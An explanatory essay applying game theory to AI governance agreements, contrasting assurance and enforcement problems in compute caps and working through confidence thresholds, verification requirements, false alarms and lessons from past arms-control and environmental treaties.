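# Assurance problems and enforcement problems in proposals to govern AI

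## What is the difference between an assurance problem and an enforcement problem?

Proposals to govern artificial intelligence (AI) often ask rivals, such as two governments or several companies, to accept the same limit on how they develop their most capable systems. Each would accept the limit because it prefers it to a race against the others. Such an agreement has an assurance problem if a party might break it out of doubt that the others are keeping it. It has an enforcement problem if a party might break it even when it fully believes the others are keeping it, because it values a lead over rivals who hold back more than joint restraint.

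Suppose two governments agree to cap the computing power that anyone may use for a single training run, in which a developer runs large amounts of data through a model to form its abilities. A year later, one of the governments authorises a secret run above the limit. Its officials may have heard rumours of a hidden data centre abroad and fear falling behind, or they may be confident that the other side has kept its word and see a chance to pull ahead. An inspector who found the run could not tell the motive from the hardware. But the motive matters a good deal for the remedy, because proof of the rival's compliance would have stopped the fearful government but might have encouraged the ambitious one.

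Thomas Hobbes distinguished the two motives in 1651. In a passage quoted in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024), a survey of economic models of conflict, he wrote that competition makes men invade for gain and that "diffidence", meaning distrust, makes them invade for safety.

### Two tables

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the difference precise. Each side either keeps within the agreed limit (restrains) or develops AI as fast as it can (races). A side's payoff is C when both restrain, T when it races alone, R when both race, and S when it restrains alone. A higher payoff means an outcome the side prefers.

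Other texts use different letters, and the meaning of R varies. In the common notation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) follows, R is the "reward" for joint cooperation, marked C above, and P is the outcome in which both sides defect. The political scientist Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, writes CC, DC, DD and CD for C, T, R and S. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, a paper on the contest to build AI that matches the best humans in every cognitive domain, use N, UR, R and UN, where R means that both sides race, as it does here.

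In the assurance problem, C = 4, T = 3, R = 2 and S = 0. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| Assurance problem | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The enforcement problem changes a single number. Racing alone now brings 5.

| Enforcement problem | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

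In the assurance table, A's best choice is to do whatever B does. If B restrains, A gets 4 by restraining and 3 by racing, so A restrains. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 2 by racing, so A races. The table is symmetric, so B's best choice likewise matches A's. Both restraining and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, which game theorists call Nash equilibria, because neither side gains by switching alone. A side that switches alone loses 1 if both were restraining and 2 if both were racing. The outcomes in which one side restrains and the other races are unstable, because either side would gain by switching.

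In the enforcement table, A still does better by racing if B races, since 2 is more than 0. But A now also does better by racing if B restrains itself, since 5 is more than 4. The same holds for B, so the only stable outcome is that both race and each gets 2. Both would prefer joint restraint, which gives each 4, but either side could then gain 1 by racing.

The assurance table is called the stag hunt, after a passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters who stay at their posts will trap a stag together, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. In Jervis's version, every hunter ranks the outcomes the same way, with the shared stag first. The hunt can still fail because a hunter may suspect that another does not understand the situation, cannot control himself at the sight of a rabbit, or distrusts some third member of the party. If he voices his suspicion, he makes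 things worse, because the others then have a reason to expect him to leave.

The enforcement table is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story by the mathematician Albert Tucker. In the story, a prosecutor questions two accomplices separately and gives each a reason to confess whatever the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that each player needs to know only his own payoffs to see why he should confess. A hunter also has to judge what the other hunters will do before he can decide.

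Amartya Sen (1967) introduced this pair of games to economics in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, a paper about how much a society should save for later generations. Hammond (2008) sets out the distinction in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*. In what Sen called the isolation paradox, each of many players does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, though all would prefer that everyone cooperated. In the assurance problem, cooperating is a player's best choice if and only if all the others cooperate. With two players, the isolation paradox is the prisoner's dilemma, as Karbowski (2016) points out in *Discussion on the Social Rate of Discount*. "Enforcement problem" is thus a newer label for Sen's isolation paradox, named after its remedy.

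### How much confidence restraint requires

Saying that a side in an assurance problem restrains "if it trusts the other" leaves open how much trust it needs. The payoffs supply the answer. Let p be the probability that A assigns to B's restraint. If A restrains, its expected payoff is pC + (1 − p)S. If A races, its expected payoff is pT + (1 − p)R. Restraining is at least as good when

p(C − T) ≥ (1 − p)(R − S).

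The left side is what A would throw away by racing against a partner who restrains, weighted by how likely that partner is. The right side is what A would lose by restraining against a racer, weighted in the same way. If C is above T, solving for p gives the confidence threshold, the lowest probability of B's restraint at which A should restrain:

p ≥ (R − S) / ((C − T) + (R − S)).

With the numbers in the assurance table, this threshold is 2 / (1 + 2), or 2/3. If two governments each think the other is 60 per cent likely to hold back, both will race, even though both would prefer that neither did. Each will then see the other racing and may well conclude that its doubts were justified.

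No such threshold exists in the enforcement table. There C − T is −1, so the left side of the inequality is negative for any p above zero, while the right side is never negative. At p = 0, the left side is 0 and the right side is 2. Even at p = 1, when A is certain that B will restrain, A gets 5 from racing and 4 from restraining. The formula gives a required probability of 2, which is impossible, so reassurance alone cannot work.

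The order of the payoffs determines which problem two sides face, but the threshold depends on the size of the payoffs. Suppose a government in an assurance problem comes to believe that restraining alone would be a disaster, so S falls from 0 to −8. Its threshold rises from 2/3 to 10/11, about 91 per cent, though it values joint restraint as much as before. Jervis considers this fear of exploitation the strongest driver of mistrust between states, and compares a state that feels it to a hunter close to starvation, who will take the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. The American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb centred on how bad restraining alone would be. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead. Advocates answered that if the Soviet Union got the weapon first, catastrophe was "all but certain".

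Any measure that raises C or S, or lowers T or R, lowers the threshold, so there are ways to encourage restraint besides persuading each side that the other will comply. Jervis likewise recommends increasing the gains from cooperation, reducing the harm to a party that others exploit, reducing the gains from exploiting it, and making the race itself less attractive.

Assurance is harder to get in a larger group, because in Sen's version a player cooperates only if all the others do. Suppose a company has ten rivals, and any one of them could spoil the bargain by racing. With the payoffs in the assurance table, the company needs to be two-thirds sure that all ten will show restraint. If the rivals choose independently, it needs to be a little over 96 per cent confident in each.

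### Where the doubt comes from

The formula takes p as given, but Jervis's account of the security dilemma helps explain why p may be low even between states that mean each other no harm. The dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but a navy of that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, so Germany had reason to fear it whatever British ministers intended. The same problem could arise under a training cap. If a government built spare data centres as insurance against cheating by others, foreign governments would find it hard to tell whether it was preparing to cheat.

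Officials who do not see this tend to make it worse. Jervis describes officials who know their own country's arms are defensive and assume other countries know it too. When a rival arms in response, they conclude that it must be aggressive, because a peaceful country would have had nothing to fear.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky use "security dilemma" only for games of the stag hunt type, where fear causes the bad outcome, but they note that some writers apply it to games of the prisoner's dilemma type. Jervis discusses both games and distinguishes them by motive. In the stag hunt a state races only to protect itself, while in the prisoner's dilemma it also has offensive reasons.

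### Mixed cases and deadlock

The two sides can also have different preferences. Suppose A is tempted (T = 5) and B is not (T = 3). A races whatever B does. B would restrain if A did, but B can work out that A will race, and B would then get 2 from racing and 0 from restraining. So both race. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "common knowledge" version of the prisoner's dilemma, because B has to know A's preferences as well as its own.

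A restraint on A would help here, but B's goodwill and assurances about B would not. If A faced a penalty of 2 for racing alone, its payoff from doing so would fall from 5 to 3, and both sides would have the payoffs in the assurance table. Hammond treats converting an isolation paradox into an assurance problem as the natural aim for anyone who wants cooperation. But the race remains a stable outcome after the conversion, and each side still needs two-thirds confidence in the other, including confidence that the penalty is real.

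In practice, neither side may know whether it faces a mixed case. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's basic model, each player is either "normal", with stag hunt preferences, or "bad", with prisoner's dilemma preferences, and knows only its own type. With the payoffs used above, a normal government will race if it thinks the chance that its rival is bad is above one third. A normal rival that knows about this distrust will race too. Two governments with stag hunt preferences can therefore both end up racing, as they would in a prisoner's dilemma.

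Deadlock is a different obstacle. A side is in deadlock if it prefers the race to joint restraint, so that R is above C. A government might hold that preference because it expects to win, or because it thinks the technology too valuable to delay for anyone. Swap two numbers in the enforcement table, making C = 2 and R = 4, and racing is still the better choice against either move. But the government no longer regrets the result. A tempted government would sign an agreement that truly bound both sides, since it prefers 4 to 2. A government in deadlock would turn the same agreement down even if inspectors could see everything and penalties were certain, and one such government is enough to prevent a bargain between two. Only a change in what it wants or expects, or a large enough payment or threat, would bring it in. (Jervis also uses the word "deadlock", but for the outcome in which neither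 side cooperates, whatever the sides think of it.)

Other orderings are possible. If both sides regard a race as the worst outcome, worse even than restraining alone, but each would still like to race alone, the game becomes what Jervis and others call Chicken. Each side then tries to convince the other that it will not give way, because the other's best reply to a convincing threat is to back down. A 1983 article, *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argues more generally that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. A single simultaneous choice between two moves leaves out bargaining, partial compliance and the chance to respond. It is much safer to use the tables to ask what each side wants than to predict what it will do.

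### Verifying and enforcing

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement. Enforcement means ensuring that a party would lose more than it gains by violating the agreement, either through penalties or through a response by the other side, such as resuming its own development. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* draws on political economy to describe enforcement as a deterrence strategy that works through what leaders expect to happen if they do not comply. Punishment after a violation is only part of this strategy, and it is not needed if deterrence succeeds.

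In an assurance problem, verification alone can be enough to bring about cooperation. Evidence of B's compliance raises A's estimate of p, and once p passes the threshold, A wants to show restraint. Jervis recommends inspection for this situation, in which each side will cooperate if it expects the other to. He cautions that even a perfect inspection system cannot guarantee that the other side will not turn aggressive later, though it can relieve present worries and give some warning. Breaking a large bargain into small steps has a similar effect, since each side sees how the other behaved at the last step and risks little on the next.

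In an enforcement problem, the same evidence doesn't change either government's choice unless violations have consequences. If both governments could see each other's data centres perfectly but the payoffs stayed the same, both would still race. Verification matters because it lets one side respond to the other's violation, and the response need not come from a court or an international agency. Jervis notes that when the prisoner's dilemma repeats indefinitely, racing is no longer the only rational choice. With the payoffs above, a government that breaks the cap gets 5 instead of 4 in the first year. If the other side then races permanently, the violator loses 2 in every later year. If the violator values each year's payoff at a fraction d of the previous year's, breaking the cap leaves it no better off when 2d/(1 − d) is at least 1, that is, when d is at least 1/3. The threat depends on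 the other side noticing the violation and on the violator having something to lose in later years. If a single year of racing secured a permanent lead, the other side could no longer punish the violator by racing.

An assurance problem may call for penalties as well as verification. Rawls (1999) argues this in *A Theory of Justice*, which adopts Sen's distinction, using the example of funding public goods such as national defence. Even citizens who are all willing to pay want to know that the others are paying, and in a large community they don't know one another well enough to take it on trust. An effective system of fines assures them of this, and the authorities may never have to impose one. Two governments that watch each other closely might manage without penalties, but forty developers might need them even if every one preferred joint restraint.

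These labels describe what the parties want, not the proposal itself. The same training cap poses an assurance problem for governments that think an unchecked race would endanger even the winner, and an enforcement problem for governments that think a lone lead would be worth having. A change of leadership can move a country from one group to the other even if the text stays the same. Jervis counts governments' inability to bind their successors among the difficulties that states face and Rousseau's hunters do not. Analysts can also disagree about which problem governments face now. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, with a payoff of 4 for racing alone (T) and 3 for joint restraint (C). They then dispute that case, arguing that racing is more dangerous and winning less decisive than its advocates suppose. If they are right, T is lower than the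 advocates think and may fall below C.

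## How much verification does each problem require?

A monitor may be a team of inspectors, a satellite or a device on a chip. The payoffs C, T, R and S determine how good it must be to reassure a government willing to comply or to deter one tempted to cheat.

### Reassuring a willing government

In the assurance table (C = 4, T = 3, R = 2, S = 0), A's threshold for restraint is a 2/3 probability that B will keep to the cap. Suppose A puts that probability at 1/2, so it races without further evidence. Now suppose a monitor inspects B's data centres and issues either a clean report or an alarm before A decides. The report is clean with probability 0.95 if B is restraining and 0.40 if B is racing.

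Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives A's belief after a clean report. The chance that B restrains and the report is clean is 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.475. The chance that B races and the report is clean is 0.5 × 0.40, or 0.20. The probability that a clean report comes from a restraining rival is therefore

0.475 / (0.475 + 0.20) ≈ 0.70.

That is above A's threshold of 2/3, so A exercises restraint. The monitor could miss up to 47.5 per cent of violations and A would still reach the threshold.

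In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill (1991) separates two ingredients of such a judgement: the observer's prior belief and the strength of the evidence, which depends on how much likelier the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Here a clean report is about 2.4 times as likely from a restraining rival as from a racing one (0.95 / 0.40). That turns even odds into 2.4 to 1, which is more than the 2 to 1 that A needs. An equally reasonable but more suspicious government, which starts out thinking the chance of B's restraint is only 1/3, would end at 54 per cent after the same report and would race.

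If S falls to −10, restraining alone would be a disaster for A. The threshold becomes 12/13, or odds of 12 to 1, and the earlier monitor is now far too weak. Starting from even odds, A needs a clean report to be 12 times as likely from a restraining rival as from a violating one. The monitor can then miss at most 0.95 / 12 of violations, about 8 per cent, so it must catch about 92 per cent. This is still an assurance problem, because A still prefers joint restraint to every other outcome.

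This matters for a claim in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on a possible race between the United States and China to build artificial superintelligence. The paper argues that such a race is a "trust dilemma", its term for an assurance problem, and that verification could therefore be far from perfect and still suffice, because the critical probability falls as the gap between joint restraint and a joint race widens. In its example, with the payoffs read in the order the argument needs, C = 10, T = 2, R = 1 and S = 0, which gives a critical probability of only 1/9. But S, the payoff for restraint when the other side races, can fall without changing the gap between C and R. In the same example, the critical probability is 58 per cent when S is −10 and 93 per cent when S is −100. The paper assumes that states regard being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case, so its conclusion about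 verification depends on a further premise, that a race is nearly as bad as losing one. It argues for that premise at length, on the grounds that a race could bring war or loss of control over the AI. A government that accepts these dangers but still thinks losing would be much worse needs a very good monitor.

### Deterring a tempted government

In the enforcement table, where T = 5, a clean report doesn't help, so the monitor has to change what A expects from a breakout, meaning a secret or sudden violation meant to gain a lead before the other side can answer. Let q be the chance that B finds the breakout in time. If B does, it resumes its own development and both sides race, so A gets R. If B does not, A gets T. The expected payoff from a breakout is (1 − q)T + qR, and the payoff from complying is C, so complying is at least as good when

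q ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

With T = 5, C = 4 and R = 2, the minimum chance of detection is 1/3. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) derives an equivalent condition in a model of a pause in frontier AI development and, with somewhat different payoffs, gets a minimum of about 32 per cent. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004) gives the same rule in the older theory of inspections: a state will comply if its chance of escaping detection is below 1 / (1 + d/b), where d is its gain from an undetected violation and b is its loss from a detected one. With the payoffs above, d is 1 and b is 2, so the chance of escape must be below 2/3.

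The formula assumes that a finding returns both sides to the race, as if the violator had gained nothing in the meantime. If A kept part of its head start and got 3.5 after discovery, the minimum detection rate would double to 2/3. If it got 4 or more, no rate of detection would deter it. A fine of 3 on top of the return to racing would lower the minimum to 1/6. Raising C from 4 to 4.5 would have the same effect, which is why the design of the agreement matters. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of controls built into AI hardware, argues that an agreement is more stable the more it reduces the risk of catastrophe, because a state that abandons it gives up more safety.

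The minimum also rises with the prize, T. It is 3/4 if T is 10, and T would have to reach 27 before the enforcement problem required the 92 per cent that the assurance problem required when S was −10. S does not appear in the formula because B's suffering does not affect A's temptation.

Verification that is just enough to deter a breakout can still leave an attempt likely to succeed. At the minimum q of 1/3, a breakout that A attempts anyway succeeds two times in three, and in Gan's example about 68 per cent of the time. A government that is sure it has judged its rival's payoffs correctly may accept this, but one that fears its rival is reckless, or has more to gain than it lets on, may want to limit the chance of success directly. Keeping that chance at or below 10 per cent requires q to be at least 0.9, whatever the payoffs.

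The minimum of 1/3 also presumes that A is already certain of B's restraint. At exactly 1/3, A is indifferent between complying and cheating even then, so the slightest doubt about B tips it into racing. A better monitor helps in two ways. It lowers the expected payoff from racing alone, and it raises the expected payoff from restraining alone, because A would probably learn of B's breakout in time to answer it. If both sides have such a monitor, the confidence threshold becomes

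(1 − q)(R − S) / ((1 − q)(R − S) + (C − T) + q(T − R)).

In the enforcement table, this is 1 when q is 1/3, 1/2 when q is 0.6, and about 0.11 when q is 0.9. So good monitoring can turn an enforcement problem into an assurance problem and then make that problem easier.

### From a finding to a response

A finding deters only if it comes early enough. *Timely inspection and deterrence* models inspections with a "critical time", the longest interval within which inspectors must detect a violation for the agreement to meet its purpose. For AI agreements, the response window is the time from the start of a breakout to the point at which responding no longer helps. Gan supposes that findings arrive at random at a steady monthly rate m, so the chance of one within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). With the enforcement payoffs above, deterrence requires m to be at least ln(3/2) / w, or about 0.405 / w. The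 monitor can therefore take about 30 months on average to find a violation if the window is 12 months, but no more than about 7 months if the window is 3 months. If the injured side needs two of those three months to decide and to restart its own programme, the average must fall to about two and a half months.

Avenhaus has a similar model in which a thorough annual inspection is certain to uncover any violation, but the violator's profit grows each week until then. If the penalty exceeds a full year's profit, the annual inspection is enough, and extra visits would only add false alarms. Otherwise, the inspectors need interim visits. A training run that could secure a lead within weeks would call for nearly continuous observation.

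The evidence must also be reliable when a government tries to hide a violation. A government planning a breakout will study the monitor first, so q has to be the detection rate for concealed violations. O'Neill points out this difficulty with seismic networks, which analysts calibrated on past nuclear explosions that nobody had tried to conceal. The miss rate of 0.40 in the reassurance example must likewise be the rate for concealed racing, because a rival that races out of fear will hide it too. In an assurance problem, however, a government that is holding back has strong reason to make the inspectors' work easier, at least until openness begins to expose its military secrets.

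Enforcement also requires attribution, which means identifying who is responsible for a violation. Suppose inspectors find an undeclared computing cluster in a third country but cannot tell whose it is. The injured side does not know whom to penalise, and a government that expects to remain anonymous has little reason to fear a penalty. In an assurance problem, the discovery would weaken cooperation even without attribution, because a company that will hold back only if all ten of its rivals do would now doubt that they are all holding back.

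The injured side must also want to carry out the response. In the enforcement table, B gets 2 by resuming the race and 0 by waiting, so its threat to resume is credible. Gan shows that this holds only if B's strategic position is worth more to it than the extra cost and danger of having two countries race instead of one. Suppose B comes to believe that a two-sided race would probably end in catastrophe, so that R is −1 for B while S is still 0. B would then not resume the race after discovering the breakout, and A, anticipating this, would expect a payoff of 5 whether or not it was caught. Stronger evidence that a race is dangerous can therefore make both governments value the agreement more while weakening the threat that upholds it. Such an agreement would need a penalty other than a return to racing.

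### False alarms and missed violations

In 1979 the American defence secretary, Harold Brown, said that when the intelligence community rated verification, "high confidence" meant a 90 to 100 per cent chance of detecting a violation. O'Neill objects that no single number can describe a monitor, because a monitor that always raised the alarm would never miss a violation. Describing one takes at least two numbers: the chance of an alarm when there is a violation and the chance of an alarm when there is none. Demanding stronger proof before making an accusation lowers both chances.

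In the assurance problem, if a violation by B goes undetected, A keeps restraining itself while B races. A then gets S instead of R, a loss of 2, or of 12 if S is −10. After a false alarm, A races although B was keeping the agreement. A loses 1 at first (C − T) and 2 once B races in response. B loses too, since mutual restraint was the best outcome for both.

When exploitation would be disastrous, both missed violations and false alarms must be rare. A government with a great deal to lose can't simply tolerate more false alarms in order to miss fewer violations, because its rival can take those false alarms into account. Suppose S is −10 for both governments and false alarms occur 10 per cent of the time. B can then be at most 90 per cent sure that A will show restraint. B races because it would need to be at least 12/13, or about 92 per cent, sure to show restraint itself.

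In the enforcement problem, by contrast, a tempted government may welcome a false alarm as an excuse to race, because it gains by racing while its rival holds back. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a government that may end up in a race anyway gets less from complying. If a compliant government faces a false alarm with probability α, and the alarm returns both sides to the race, the minimum q rises from 1/3 to (1 + 2α) / 3, which is 40 per cent when α is 10 per cent.

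Avenhaus also finds that an inspector who is sure a state is complying would rather not inspect, since inspections could then produce only false alarms. A state that foresaw this would cheat. In the model, the inspector can prevent this by credibly announcing its rule in advance and accepting the lowest rate of false alarms at which the state still chooses to comply. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018), a study of deception in network security, reaches the compatible result that detectors tuned to catch more deception encourage more honesty than detectors tuned to avoid false alarms.

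When few parties cheat, most of a monitor's alarms can be false. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on the theory of inspections, observes that inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases and that both sides want to avoid false alarms. Suppose 2 per cent of parties cheat in a given year. If a monitor catches 60 per cent of them and wrongly accuses 5 per cent of the rest, about four out of five of its alarms will be false.

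O'Neill gives an example in which a better monitor leaves more doubt after an alarm. The old monitor catches 30 per cent of violations and wrongly accuses 20 per cent of compliant states. The new one catches 76 per cent and wrongly accuses 10 per cent. Because the inspected state knows about the improvement, the chance that it cheats falls from 53 per cent to 12 per cent. After an alarm, the observer is 63 per cent sure of a violation with the old monitor but only 50 per cent sure with the new one, because it thinks cheating is unlikely under such good surveillance. O'Neill's model was a reply to Reagan administration officials who wanted agreements that left little ambiguity. It shows that they were asking for the wrong thing, since the new monitor deters far more cheating and serves the observer better overall.

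The harm from a false alarm depends on how the accuser responds. If the accuser resumes development, the two sides still have time to correct the mistake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a worse case, in which a government wrongly believes that a rival is training its most advanced system in a particular data centre and considers firing missiles at it, at the risk of nuclear escalation. A policy of military strikes would need much stronger evidence than a policy of matching the rival's development.

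### Repetition and its limit

When the governments choose again every year, the threat of a permanent race can deter cheating even if the monitor misses some violations. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, proves the exact condition for an agreement that ends for good at the first alarm. Let a be the probability that the monitor catches a violation in the year it happens, and let d again measure a government's patience. Cheating does not pay if

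(1 − d)(T − C) ≤ d × a × (C − R).

With the enforcement payoffs, the annual chance of detection, a, must be at least (1 − d) / 2d, where d measures a government's patience. A government with d = 0.5 must face a 50 per cent chance of detection each year, while a more patient one with d = 0.8 need only face 12.5 per cent. Dasdan also proves that no other arrangement based on the public record can do better at sustaining full cooperation, as long as the others cannot push a violator's payoff below R. The result assumes no false alarms and no outside sanctions, and Dasdan has no measurements of patience or detection for AI.

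The assumption about false alarms is demanding if the punishment lasts forever. If the monitor has a 5 per cent chance each year of wrongly accusing each of two compliant governments, an agreement nobody has broken has a 64 per cent chance of collapsing within ten years. A shorter punishment would limit the damage, but it would also deter violators less.

Patience no longer helps deter a breakout if a single one can secure a permanent lead. Suppose that a breakout that B fails to answer in time is worth 5 to A in every later year, a timely finding leads to 2 a year, and complying brings 4 a year. Greater patience now raises the value of all three outcomes in the same proportion, so deterrence depends entirely on the chance of catching the first breakout in time. The minimum chance of a timely finding is again 1/3, even for the government with d = 0.8.

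### Why a race can follow even with good monitoring

B's conduct is a choice that depends on what B expects A to do, though the Bayesian example treated it as a fact for A to discover. A report that found no violations by B last year therefore does not establish what B will do next year if B has begun to doubt that A will comply.

Equilibrium selection theory is an attempt to predict which stable outcome players will reach when there is more than one. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed one of its criteria, risk dominance, which compares what each player loses by deviating alone from each outcome. In a symmetric two-player game, the outcome with the larger loss is risk-dominant. In the assurance table, a player loses 1 by deviating from joint restraint and 2 by deviating from the joint race, so the race is risk-dominant. Restraint would be risk-dominant only if the confidence threshold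 were below 1/2.

*Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) describes a bet that shows why people might hesitate to cooperate even when both would gain by it. You win $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if that person declines, so you would need to be 90 per cent sure that the other person will accept. Van Damme and Carlsson expect many people to decline even after a chance to talk it over.

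There is also a formal argument for the criterion. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) proves that when two players with two choices each observe the payoffs with small errors, they are forced to the risk-dominant outcome as those errors shrink towards zero. In an arms race, there are some payoffs for which racing is best whatever the other side does. A government whose estimate falls just outside that range must allow that its rival's estimate may fall inside it, so it races too. That gives a government with a slightly more hopeful estimate a reason to race, and so on. The chain stops only at payoffs where even odds of the rival's restraint are enough to make restraint worthwhile.

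Continuous monitoring can move the threshold below 1/2 if the chance of a timely finding is high enough. By the formula given earlier, that chance must be above 1/3 in the assurance table, 60 per cent in the enforcement table, and about 85 per cent in the assurance table with S = −10. These figures do not carry over to an agreement among many companies, because the leading theories of equilibrium selection disagree when there are more than two players.

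The two sides may also lack common knowledge, which exists when each knows a fact, knows that the other knows it, knows that the other knows this, and so on indefinitely. If A privately receives a clean report on B, B may not know that A's doubts are gone, and B's own doubts about A remain. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) describes a case where only one of two players learns which coordination game they are in. Even if many statements like "I know that you know that I know" are true, the players' situation is very different from common knowledge. Inspectors could avoid much of this difficulty by reporting their findings with both governments present.

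Even a remote possibility that the other side will race regardless can undo restraint. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004) models an arms race between two players who almost certainly have stag hunt preferences, with a small chance that either will arm whatever happens. An earlier version of the paper shows that this chance can be arbitrarily small and still make an arms race certain. The few committed racers frighten the players who are nearly indifferent, and those players' arming frightens more cautious ones. The same version also shows that if the chance of a committed racer is small enough, letting the players first exchange messages that don't affect their payoffs creates an equilibrium in which an arms race is very unlikely. Talks and inspections may therefore each do something the other can't. Similarly, in Gan's model, joint racing remains a stable outcome even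 when the monitor is good enough to deter a breakout.

### What each problem requires

All the figures use C = 4 and R = 2. S is 0 unless the table gives another value.

| | Assurance problem (T = 3) | Enforcement problem (T = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of monitoring | Raise each side's confidence in the other above the threshold | Make a breakout pay less than compliance |
| Minimum for a single choice | From even odds, with 5% false alarms: catch about 53% of violations, or 92% if S = −10 | A 1/3 chance of a timely finding, for a side already certain of the other's restraint |
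| Timely detection needed for restraint to be risk-dominant | Above 33%, or 85% if S = −10 | Above 60% |
| What raises the requirement | Low initial trust; a worse outcome from restraining alone | A larger prize; a lead that survives discovery; false alarms |
| Timing | Before each side decides, with later warnings as a safeguard | Early enough to leave time for a response |
| Evidence | Convincing to the other side, and preferably shared | Reliable against concealment, and able to identify the violator |
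| Response | Freedom to resume development | A response the injured side would rather carry out than forgo |
| Effect of a false alarm | Can start a race that neither side wanted | Gives a tempted side an excuse and makes compliance less rewarding |
| Effect of a missed violation | Leaves a restraining side exposed | Leaves it exposed and makes further cheating more attractive |

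## What do earlier treaties show about reassurance and punishment?

Governments have accepted limits on missiles, biological weapons and ozone-destroying chemicals, and scholars have long argued about why states mostly comply. One camp thinks states generally intend to comply but need clear rules, information and sometimes help. The other thinks states comply because their treaties require little of them, and that more demanding treaties would need stronger punishments. Roughly, the first camp expects assurance problems and the second expects enforcement problems in any agreement that matters.

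### The argument over compliance

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue for the first camp. They concede that nobody can measure how often states keep their treaties. Iraq respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and there is no obvious way to score that record. They therefore treat a general tendency to comply as a working assumption. They argue that a government saves effort by following a rule instead of constantly recalculating its interests, and that it usually helped to write the rule, often over several years. Officials also seem to feel bound by treaties, which would explain why they negotiate the wording so hard.

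Chayes and Chayes usually blame states' failures to comply with treaties on vague wording, a lack of capacity or the time that large changes take. The first American-Soviet agreement on long-range missiles, SALT I, banned deliberate concealment from the other side's satellites, yet the United States put opaque shelters over its silos during building work. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption, mostly because poorer governments lacked the expertise. Chayes and Chayes consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use. They compare treaties to speed limits, which most drivers exceed slightly, and say the authorities' task is to keep violations within a tolerable range.

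Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but deny that this makes punishment unimportant. They imagine a school board member who decides rehearsals are useless because an orchestra rehearsed less and made no more mistakes, when it may have switched to easier pieces. States can likewise choose easy treaties. Judging whether enforcement matters therefore requires knowing a treaty's "depth of cooperation", which they measure by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

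Their model shows why deeper agreements need stronger punishment. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. As the cut deepens, each country's gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. To sustain a 5 per cent cut, each country must expect cheating to bring two periods of retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the assumed payoffs and patience, but the pattern matches the enforcement table, where a larger prize for racing alone requires a stronger deterrent.

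Downs and colleagues offer suggestive historical evidence. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent, which vague treaty wording cannot explain. Oil tankers routinely broke international limits on discharges until a new agreement in 1978 required them to carry separate ballast tanks. Ports could detain ships that lacked the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. Chayes and Chayes could fairly reply that a missing tank is also much easier to see than a discharge at sea. The tanker case supports both better information and stronger penalties but can't separate their effects.

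The two camps' views are closest on the radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. This one was about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across Siberia. Chayes and Chayes stress that the United States never seriously considered leaving the treaty and that the Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. But they also report that Washington would not move forward on future arms agreements without a solution, a penalty that no clause in the treaty provided for. Dai, another scholar of compliance, likewise reads the work of Downs and colleagues as showing that expected punishment helped to sustain some American-Soviet agreements that had no formal enforcement provisions.

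James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) adds a bargaining stage before enforcement, in which states have to settle on one of many possible agreements and each wants the terms that favour it. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, enforcement is easier, as in the repeated game, but favourable terms are also worth more, so each side has more reason to hold out for them.

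Suppose a government with the enforcement payoffs could win terms worth an extra 0.5 a year by refusing to sign for a year while both sides race. It loses 2 by waiting, the difference between C and R. If it values each year's payoff at half the previous year's, the better terms are worth 0.5, so it signs now. If it values each year's payoff at nine-tenths of the previous year's, they are worth 4.5, so it holds out. Yet the patient government is far easier to deter once it has signed. With permanent retaliation and no false alarms, deterring it takes less than a 6 per cent annual chance of detection, compared with 50 per cent for the impatient one. A long deadlock in talks is therefore poor evidence that an agreement would be unenforceable. It may even mean that both sides expect the agreement to last.

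### When inspection is itself a threat

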